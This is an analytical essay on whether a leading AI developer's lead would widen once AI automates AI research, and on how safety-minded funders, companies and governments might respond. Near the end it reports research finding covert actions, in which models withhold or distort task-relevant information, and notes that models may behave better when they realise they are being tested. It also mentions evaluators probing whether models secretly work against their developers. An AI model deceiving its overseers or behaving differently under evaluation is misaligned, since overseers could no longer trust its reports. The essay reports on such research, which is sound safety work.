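Kokotajlo and colleagues call the leading company in their story "OpenBrain" to avoid singling out a real one, and they put its competitors three to nine months behind. Because the story starts with a clear leader, it can't be evidence that there will be one.

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. A speed-up of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace.

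| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed-up on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | A coding assistant | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Better than the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Better than any human at AI research | 50 |

In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. Its research goes only four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and extra coders help less and less.

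A Chinese project, "DeepCent", is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. In February 2027 Chinese government spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. But it is much further behind in capability than before, because AI has sped up research so much. By August OpenBrain is working on algorithms at 25 times the ordinary speed and DeepCent at 10 times, about OpenBrain's speed in June. In those two months OpenBrain has done between 20 and 50 months' worth of ordinary work on algorithms, whereas its six-month lead in mid-2026 was worth nine months at most.

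### A lead in months of ordinary progress

Suppose one project is three months ahead, measured by the progress it would make in three months without AI's help. Its AI speeds up its research 1.5 times, and its follower's AI gives a speed-up of 1.2. After a year, the lead is

3 + 12 × (1.5 − 1.2) = 6.6 months of ordinary progress

At its own speed, the follower would need 5.5 calendar months to cover that distance. If the two finishing dates are independent, each with a standard deviation of 12 months, the earlier bell-curve formula gives the leader a 63 per cent chance of finishing first, so a year of this wouldn't settle the race. The lead grows even less if only algorithms speed up. If half of progress comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, the overall speed-ups are 1.25 for the leader and 1.1 for the follower, and the lead after a year is 4.8 months.

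If both projects have a speed-up of 1.5, the lead stays at three months of ordinary progress. The follower can now cover that distance in two calendar months, so automation has brought it closer to catching up.

Fixed speed-ups leave out the feedback from better AI to faster research, though. Suppose instead that each project's speed depends only on how good its AI is. The follower then takes the same path as the leader, three months later. The lead stays at three months, but if the leader has worked at ten times the ordinary pace for the last three months, it is 30 months of ordinary progress ahead.

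The calendar lead affects who builds AGI first, but what the winner could do to everyone else before they catch up depends on the gap in capability. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it right away, and whoever is about to come second has a strong incentive to prevent that. If the United States were three months ahead, China might consider attacking American data centres, or the two might make a deal.

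The gap would also stop growing if the leader ran out of easy improvements. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, tuning it can at most double its speed. *AI 2027* similarly cautions that a project working at 100 times the usual speed could get through five to ten years of remaining research in 18 to 36 days and then level off. A follower that was by then 30 months of ordinary progress behind, working at 10 times the usual speed, would catch up three months later. To keep its lead permanently, the leader would have to find new methods faster than its rivals could copy the old ones, or use the three months to stop them.

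### What keeps followers close

All the ways followers have caught up so far could still work during automated research. Companies publish ideas, and staff change employers. In the scenario, many of OpenBrain's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees share houses with people from other AI companies. Thieves copy its model in less than two hours by taking 4 per cent of the file from each of about 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic.

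A theft like that would erase much of the lead that compounding had built. If the follower in the example copied the leader's best model at the end of the year, the 6.6-month gap would almost close. Even if the follower then went back to a speed-up of 1.2, the leader would need ten months to get three months ahead again.

DeepCent still trails OpenBrain after its theft, mainly because it has only 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power to OpenBrain's 20. Computing power can't be copied or passed on in conversation, as ideas can. The White House draws up a plan to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50 per cent. Computing power was a poor guide to how companies ranked between 2023 and 2026, but skilled researchers were scarce then. If AI can do the researchers' work, computing power may matter more, which would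 favour a company like Google.

Imitation is harder when the leader keeps its best models to itself, as OpenBrain does, because open-weight developers can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. But an unreleased model earns no money, and the leader needs money for chips. The leader could compromise by selling a model that is less helpful to competitors. The revision notes to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card mention "frontier LLM development safeguards" that switch to an older type of model. If these apply to customers who are building their own frontier models, as the name suggests, Anthropic's rivals get less help from its AI than its own staff do.

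Sharing can also speed up AI progress, which is a drawback for anyone who wants AGI to come slowly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models laboratories whose improvements lead to further improvements. Suppose that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could keep the process going alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. With sharing, each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two laboratories, so the number of improvements grows with each round.

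In Burtsev's simulation of closed laboratories, the gaps between the three competitors gradually widen. In his open version, where they learn a lot from one another, the move from AGI to superintelligence takes 2.8 years instead of 6.1, even though each laboratory puts in less effort. He chose the parameters for illustration, so the specific durations mean little. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that keeping followers close to the leader can speed up the whole field.

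### How much research AI did in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but didn't run any measured part of it alone. The share it led was below 1 per cent in February and, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 1 per cent in March, so nearly all of the rise happened in about five months.

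Anthropic measured how automated its own work was, relying heavily on Claude to do so. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. A model may overrate its own contribution or miss work that left no written record.

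The 26 per cent is also a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If that share took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times faster. The real figure could be higher, because AI speeds up much of the other work, or lower, because people still have to check what it produces. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers, and that it didn't cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI.

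*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates. The last row below comes from an OpenAI chart that Willison reproduced.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported from Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey |
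| How often Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people | 64%, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing that OpenAI spent on running its own coding AI | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

Only METR's survey came from outside the companies, and it too relied on what people believed about their own productivity.

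Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the result must be greater than 1:

- Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which gives a return to research of about 1.
- Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's capabilities index.
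- Each extra point on the index raises research productivity by some percentage, which is the quantity they know least about.

For the product to exceed 1, each point must make research about 15 per cent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent per point, research would have become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

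The margin is smaller than it appears, because they also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But they think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold speed-up would mean a gain of only 4 per cent per point. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

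Their threshold applies to the pace of AI progress, though, and a lead can widen well below it if the leader gets a bigger speed-up than its follower. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures both rose steeply in 2026, which looks more like two companies speeding up together than one pulling away, although nobody has measured both in the same way.

Test results from the spring are consistent with this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another on Arena in March, a gap so small that voters would prefer the first-placed model to the fourth only about 53 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5.2's larger lead in November could be a first sign of divergence, but it is too recent to tell.

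### If AGI comes late, or another way

Automated research helps today's leaders most if AGI arrives soon and by present methods, because they already have the best models, the chips and the staff who know how to use them. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. If that happens, a new company would have very little time to catch up.

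Many experts expect AGI much later. Burtsev cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 50%, and a later expert panel whose median estimate was 2050. The survey's date is 21 years away, and a forecaster 21 years ago, in 2005, could not have named DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic because none of them existed.

The method could matter even more than the date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to start his own company, has long argued that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the leading companies may be using automated research to improve the wrong method. Cunningham and colleagues describe a milder version of this, in which AI becomes very good at research whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but not at finding the breakthroughs that more general abilities require.

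Suppose a company has a 40 per cent chance of building AGI first if present methods are enough, and a 10 per cent chance if they aren't. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that they are enough should give the company a 34 per cent chance overall, while someone who is 30 per cent sure should give it 19 per cent. So two people could agree about how good the company is and still disagree about whether to back it.

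Even a newcomer with the right idea might not win. OpenAI overtook Google using an idea Google had published, and a rich company could copy a newcomer's method or buy the newcomer, as Google bought DeepMind. The leaders' automated researchers might also find the new method first. That depends on whether AI can produce original ideas or only improve on existing ones, and so far there is much better evidence that it can make improvements.

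### Would outsiders notice in time?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI better than the best human coders in March 2027, but the public gets nothing comparable until July. In those four months the company does 16 to 40 months' worth of ordinary work on algorithms. Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing because OpenBrain promised to share models before "deployment" and doesn't count internal use as deployment. Public rankings would be little help, since they leave out unreleased models.

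This delay has already occurred on a small scale. OpenAI's spending on coding agents jumped in late July 2026, and Willison guesses that its staff got access to GPT-6 Astra then. If so, they were using it about five weeks before outsiders could.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and how many technical advances come from AI. They also suggest a cheap survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish its own figures regularly and to let independent evaluators from several organisations check them from inside the company. But an evaluator at one company could see only how fast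 that company was progressing. Outsiders would need comparable figures from its rivals to tell whether its lead was growing.

They would also need to recognise the change early. Burtsev finds that self-reinforcing progress can look like an ordinary acceleration when it has just begun. With speed-ups of 1.5 for the leader and 1.2 for a rival, six months would add 1.8 months of ordinary progress to the lead, or about two points on Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra's short-lived lead was about that size, so nobody could tell from the scores alone that this one was going to last. With speed-ups of 25 and 10, the gap would be unmistakable to anyone who could see the models, but it would grow by 15 months of ordinary progress every month. If a government took six months to respond, the lead would grow by another 90 months of ordinary progress in that time.

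## Working for safety without knowing who will win

By the time a lasting lead became obvious, it would probably be too late to gain much influence over the leader. A say in an AGI project is much easier to get early, while nobody knows whether the project will matter, than after better evidence arrives.

### What a say cost, and what people knew

| Year | Company | Price | What it bought | What people knew |
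|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | About $2 million | Half the company | Talented founders, with a first product more than a decade away |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | One board seat | About 40 employees, with Google the favourite |
| 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion | A capped share of future profits | Successes in video games and an early language model |
| 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million for the whole round | A minority of the shares | The team had built GPT-3 but had no product |
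| 2025 | OpenAI | $41 billion | A minority of the shares | Only three companies had led since 2023 |
| 2026 | Anthropic | About $15 billion | 1 per cent of the shares | Anthropic was in front, with OpenAI and Google close behind |

The 2019 and 2025 sums, from Microsoft and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, come from Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

In 2021, 1 per cent of Anthropic cost roughly $5 million, so the price rose about 3,000-fold in five years. People's knowledge of who would win improved much less. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) reported that several dozen projects were pursuing AGI. If that meant 40, a random pick had a 1 in 40 chance of being right. A random pick from today's three leaders has a 1 in 3 chance, about 13 times better.

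The price tends to rise with the evidence, because the evidence that would reassure a cautious donor also attracts investors with far more money. Levin and Maas pointed out that no AI lab had yet secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. They took this as a sign that nobody had a convincing plan for building AGI, because investors would have paid for one. They also thought private companies could not afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at about $80 billion a year. Google's planned capital spending is now more than twice that.

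Even a large investment may buy little control. Microsoft's $1 billion didn't get it a seat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 had more success, because their money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI restructured the following year. The investors had used their leverage to remove the limit on their profits, which a safety-minded backer would not have asked for.

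When OpenAI restructured, its agreement with California's attorney general required it to add a director who sat only on the non-profit's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had once worked there. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, notes that this still leaves only two of the non-profit's 11 directors off the company's board. The gain is modest, but the state obtained it without buying anything or having to guess in 2015 that OpenAI would succeed.

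### When a bet beats a rule

Suppose a backer can help a team that has a 30 per cent chance of building AGI first, and that this help would cut the team's risk of causing a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.3 × 10, or 3 points. A rule that cut every contender's risk by only 4 points would achieve more, because the 4-point cut would apply whoever won. Helping the team would match the rule if the team's chance of winning were 4/10, or 40 per cent.

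These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that the break-even chance depends on whether backing a team speeds up the race and whether the backer gains lasting influence. If backing the team also speeds up the race and adds 1 point of risk whoever wins, the break-even chance rises to 50 per cent. If the backer has only an even chance of gaining influence and keeping it, the expected cut in risk is 5 points instead of 10, and the break-even chance is 80 per cent. With both problems, the break-even chance is 100 per cent, so even a backer who knew the winner would reduce risk no more than the rule would.

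In June 2026 no company reached 40 per cent on Metaculus, where the favourite, Google's parent company, had 33. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, assumes that each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. On that assumption, a company level with two rivals has a one in three chance of winning, and one a year ahead of both has a 55 per cent chance. Reaching 40 per cent would take a lead of nearly four months, a little longer than the leads of 2026, which were mostly between zero and three months. But Gan chose his numbers for illustration, and his formula is about winning the main commercial prize, which may not go to whoever builds AGI first.

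### Promising to step aside

A company could promise to help whichever project wins. OpenAI made a promise like this in its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

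The clause is attractive because nobody has to choose a project years ahead. It would take effect near the end of the race, when haste is most dangerous. The leader would gain staff and computers from its closest rival and, with that rival out of the race, would have more time for precautions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tried to give itself good incentives.

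But OpenAI would first have to recognise that another project was close to AGI. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and think companies may increasingly keep them private for competitive reasons. A rival might also exaggerate its progress to make OpenAI give up.

The two-year test is hard to apply even with good information. If everyone agreed that there was a 60 per cent chance of somebody building AGI within two years, a single project would need more than five-sixths of that probability to have a better-than-even chance of being first. No company comes near that share in the forecasts. If "success" includes building AGI second or third, several projects could pass the test at once, and OpenAI would again have to pick a winner to decide which one to assist.

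It would also have to decide that a rival deserved its trust. People who started a company because an existing one worried them, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did, will probably find it very hard to decide later that a competitor should finish building AGI. An outside panel could decide instead, but OpenAI and Microsoft have abandoned a plan to have experts verify that AGI has been reached.

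It isn't clear that the promise still holds. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left it out, as Euronews (2026) reported. In June OpenAI (2026) said those principles guided its work, though the Charter was still on its website. Altman had argued for sharing AGI widely, "for no one to have the ring". His argument is a serious reason not to help one project finish first, but sharing AGI widely is a different policy from the Charter's.

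### Merging the projects

Governments could avoid having to pick a winner by combining the leading projects into one. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies did this.

A merger would remove most of the pressure on Western companies to outrun each other. Pooling their chips might also speed up the combined project and lengthen its lead over China, giving it time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work may be most valuable. The project could also use the government's best defences against theft. In Gan's model, which leaves out foreign rivals, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, and his formula implies that a single lab would choose the same slow pace as an industry under a common rule.

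China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American model, so Forethought can't say whether a merger would lengthen or shorten the lead. A government that merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. Security could improve or worsen, since a single project has fewer systems to defend but is a more tempting target.

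Forethought's biggest worry about a merger is the concentration of power. When there are several projects, each has experts who can spot wrongdoing at the others, and each has to sell good models to keep up. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. If someone inside secretly trained those systems to serve a small group, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice, and the risk of a coup would rise. Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad overall, but its best guess is that it would be bad, mainly for this reason.

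*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a government-run project might be made safer, but takes no position on whether to merge AGI projects. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and staff who disagreed could have someone represent them anonymously. The project would also keep the option of abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly.

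OpenAI's board had legal power over Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep him out after removing him. Forethought similarly asks what would stop a merged project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful. Competing companies have to monitor each other to survive, whereas a government can reverse a rule. A merger doesn't require anyone to pick the winner, but it makes the outcome depend on how well one organisation behaves.

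### Rules and a slower pace for everyone

A common rule could make all the companies more careful while leaving them separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. He believed even "an extra year or two", used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

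The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

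Before 2026, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had proposed a five-step scheme in which developers would pause when a model failed a test for dangerous abilities. In 2026, the head of a leading company himself asked for a slowdown, and his rivals publicly agreed.

Gan's model shows why agreeing might not be enough. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. The first to finish is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but isn't certain to.

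| Case in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three adopts the common rule's pace alone | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

A lab in the model accepts another month of delay if that month reduces the danger enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month added up over the whole period. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. Under a common rule, the labs accept an extra month if it lowers the hazard by 0.0025, which is what they lose by waiting a month for their profits. A racing lab demands a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much, mostly because it fears losing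 the prize and in small part because it counts only a third of the danger that its own research creates.

This is why restraint by one lab achieves only 27 per cent as much as the same restraint when it binds all three. It also explains why Gan expects little from the White House Accord that six companies signed in September. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. If safety research became more productive, the labs would feel safer and race faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

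The exact figures deserve little weight. The 75 per cent is a judgement that Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the strength of the incentive to win so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. When he starts from 25 per cent, a common rule lowers the risk to 4 per cent. The 69-month result also requires labs to cut research on capabilities to 0.06 per cent of their computing power, which is close to stopping. The version that adds up to 12 months is closer to what Amodei wants, but it still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

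The argument for slowing down depends on whether people would learn enough about safety in the extra time. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later system by almost two-thirds. If labs learned nothing about safety, a delay would only mean living longer with dangerous systems, and in his model even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

#### Will anyone enforce it?

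Amodei's first step has begun, though in a weaker form than he described. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

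Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for this work yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

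According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's six-person team has four months and can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. thezvi thinks the four organisations are good choices but the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

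Even limited access could make the companies' unreleased models easier to compare. METR has now had inside information from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Confidentiality may stop METR from publishing a comparison, but a regulator could require one. Companies might also choose lenient evaluators, so Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

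The second and third steps face more resistance. Competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. Amodei does want tighter limits on China's access to chips, so that China can't use a slowdown to pull ahead. Those limits might make a slowdown acceptable in Washington, but they probably make an agreement with Beijing harder.

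It is also unclear whether a slowdown would apply to research or only to public release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Alex Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments must restrict development worldwide because limits on release come too late. He has a point if automated research is the main danger, since a company can use its best model for research without releasing it.

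### Helping several projects at once

A donor who can't get a rule passed could still divide support among the likely winners, but this does more than backing one company only if the first dollars at each company do the most good. Suppose three companies each have a 30 per cent chance of winning, and a certain sum would cut one company's risk by 10 points. Giving it all to one company lowers the expected risk by 3 points. If a third of the money cuts a company's risk by a third as much, splitting the sum equally lowers the expected risk by 0.9 × 3.3, which is also 3 points. If a third of the money has half the effect, the split lowers it by 4.5 points.

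Published safety methods are more promising, because one company's use of a method doesn't leave less for the others. If a method cuts risk by 5 points, and the companies that adopt it have a combined 80 per cent chance of winning, it lowers the overall risk by 4 points. That is as much as the rule in the earlier example, and nobody has to choose between the companies.

AI companies already share some safety work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results, in what OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, carried out with Apollo Research, that found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. After OpenAI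 and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about rules against scheming before it acted, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

Someone who had funded Apollo would therefore have learned something about all three leading companies without investing in any of them. But OpenAI warned that rare, serious failures remained, and that models may behave better when they realise they are being tested. The training results came only from OpenAI's models, so Google and Anthropic might not adopt the method or get the same benefit.

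Safety methods can also make AI more useful and so speed up the race, as Christiano's did with ChatGPT. Giving money directly to several companies is riskier still, because it could keep in the race a competitor that would otherwise have dropped out. In Gan's model, more competitors make the race faster.

Gan finds that openness about capabilities could slow the race. If every lab published every discovery immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In Burtsev's simulation, by contrast, sharing sped up progress. The results differ because Gan assumes that pooled discoveries move the field no faster than one lab's own research would, which leaves out the effect Burtsev was studying. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the publications too. It seems much safer for a donor to fund publishing safety methods than publishing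 ways to make AI more capable.

### The reply from those who would still back one team

People who prefer to back a single team can argue that a rule achieves nothing unless it is passed and obeyed. In the earlier example the rule gained 4 points and the bet gained 3, so the rule is better only if there is more than a 75 per cent chance of that. Given what Trump and the *Global Times* said about a slowdown, few people would put the chance that high. If no rule is passed, somebody will still build AGI first, and it would be better if that team were careful.

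Amodei has relied on a version of this argument. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi criticises him for saying in January that others will go ahead regardless, which thezvi takes as a commitment to racing. Amodei (2026) put the point more constructively in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how they build it, including whether they are willing to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

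A careful team near the front can also make rules more likely. Altman promised to admit evaluators because Amodei had done so first, and a charity that made the same proposal would probably have got no answer. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone is very unlikely to win but still reduces the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. That is far less than a common rule achieves, but it means a backer could do some good by making a losing team more careful. The break-even calculation ignores this because it assumes only the winner can cause a catastrophe.

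The 75 per cent threshold is misleading for an individual donor, however, because a donor can't buy a rule, only raise the chance of getting one. If $100 million raised that chance by 5 percentage points, it would improve safety by 0.2 points. To match that, the same $100 million would have to cut the risk by about 0.7 points at a team with a 30 per cent chance of winning. That might have been easy at OpenAI in 2017, but it is much less plausible at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

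A researcher can't split her time among three companies the way a funder can split money, but one good safety researcher may still change how a company trains its models. It can make sense for her to join the team where she would have the most effect, even if that team is unlikely to win, especially if it lets her publish methods that the others can use.
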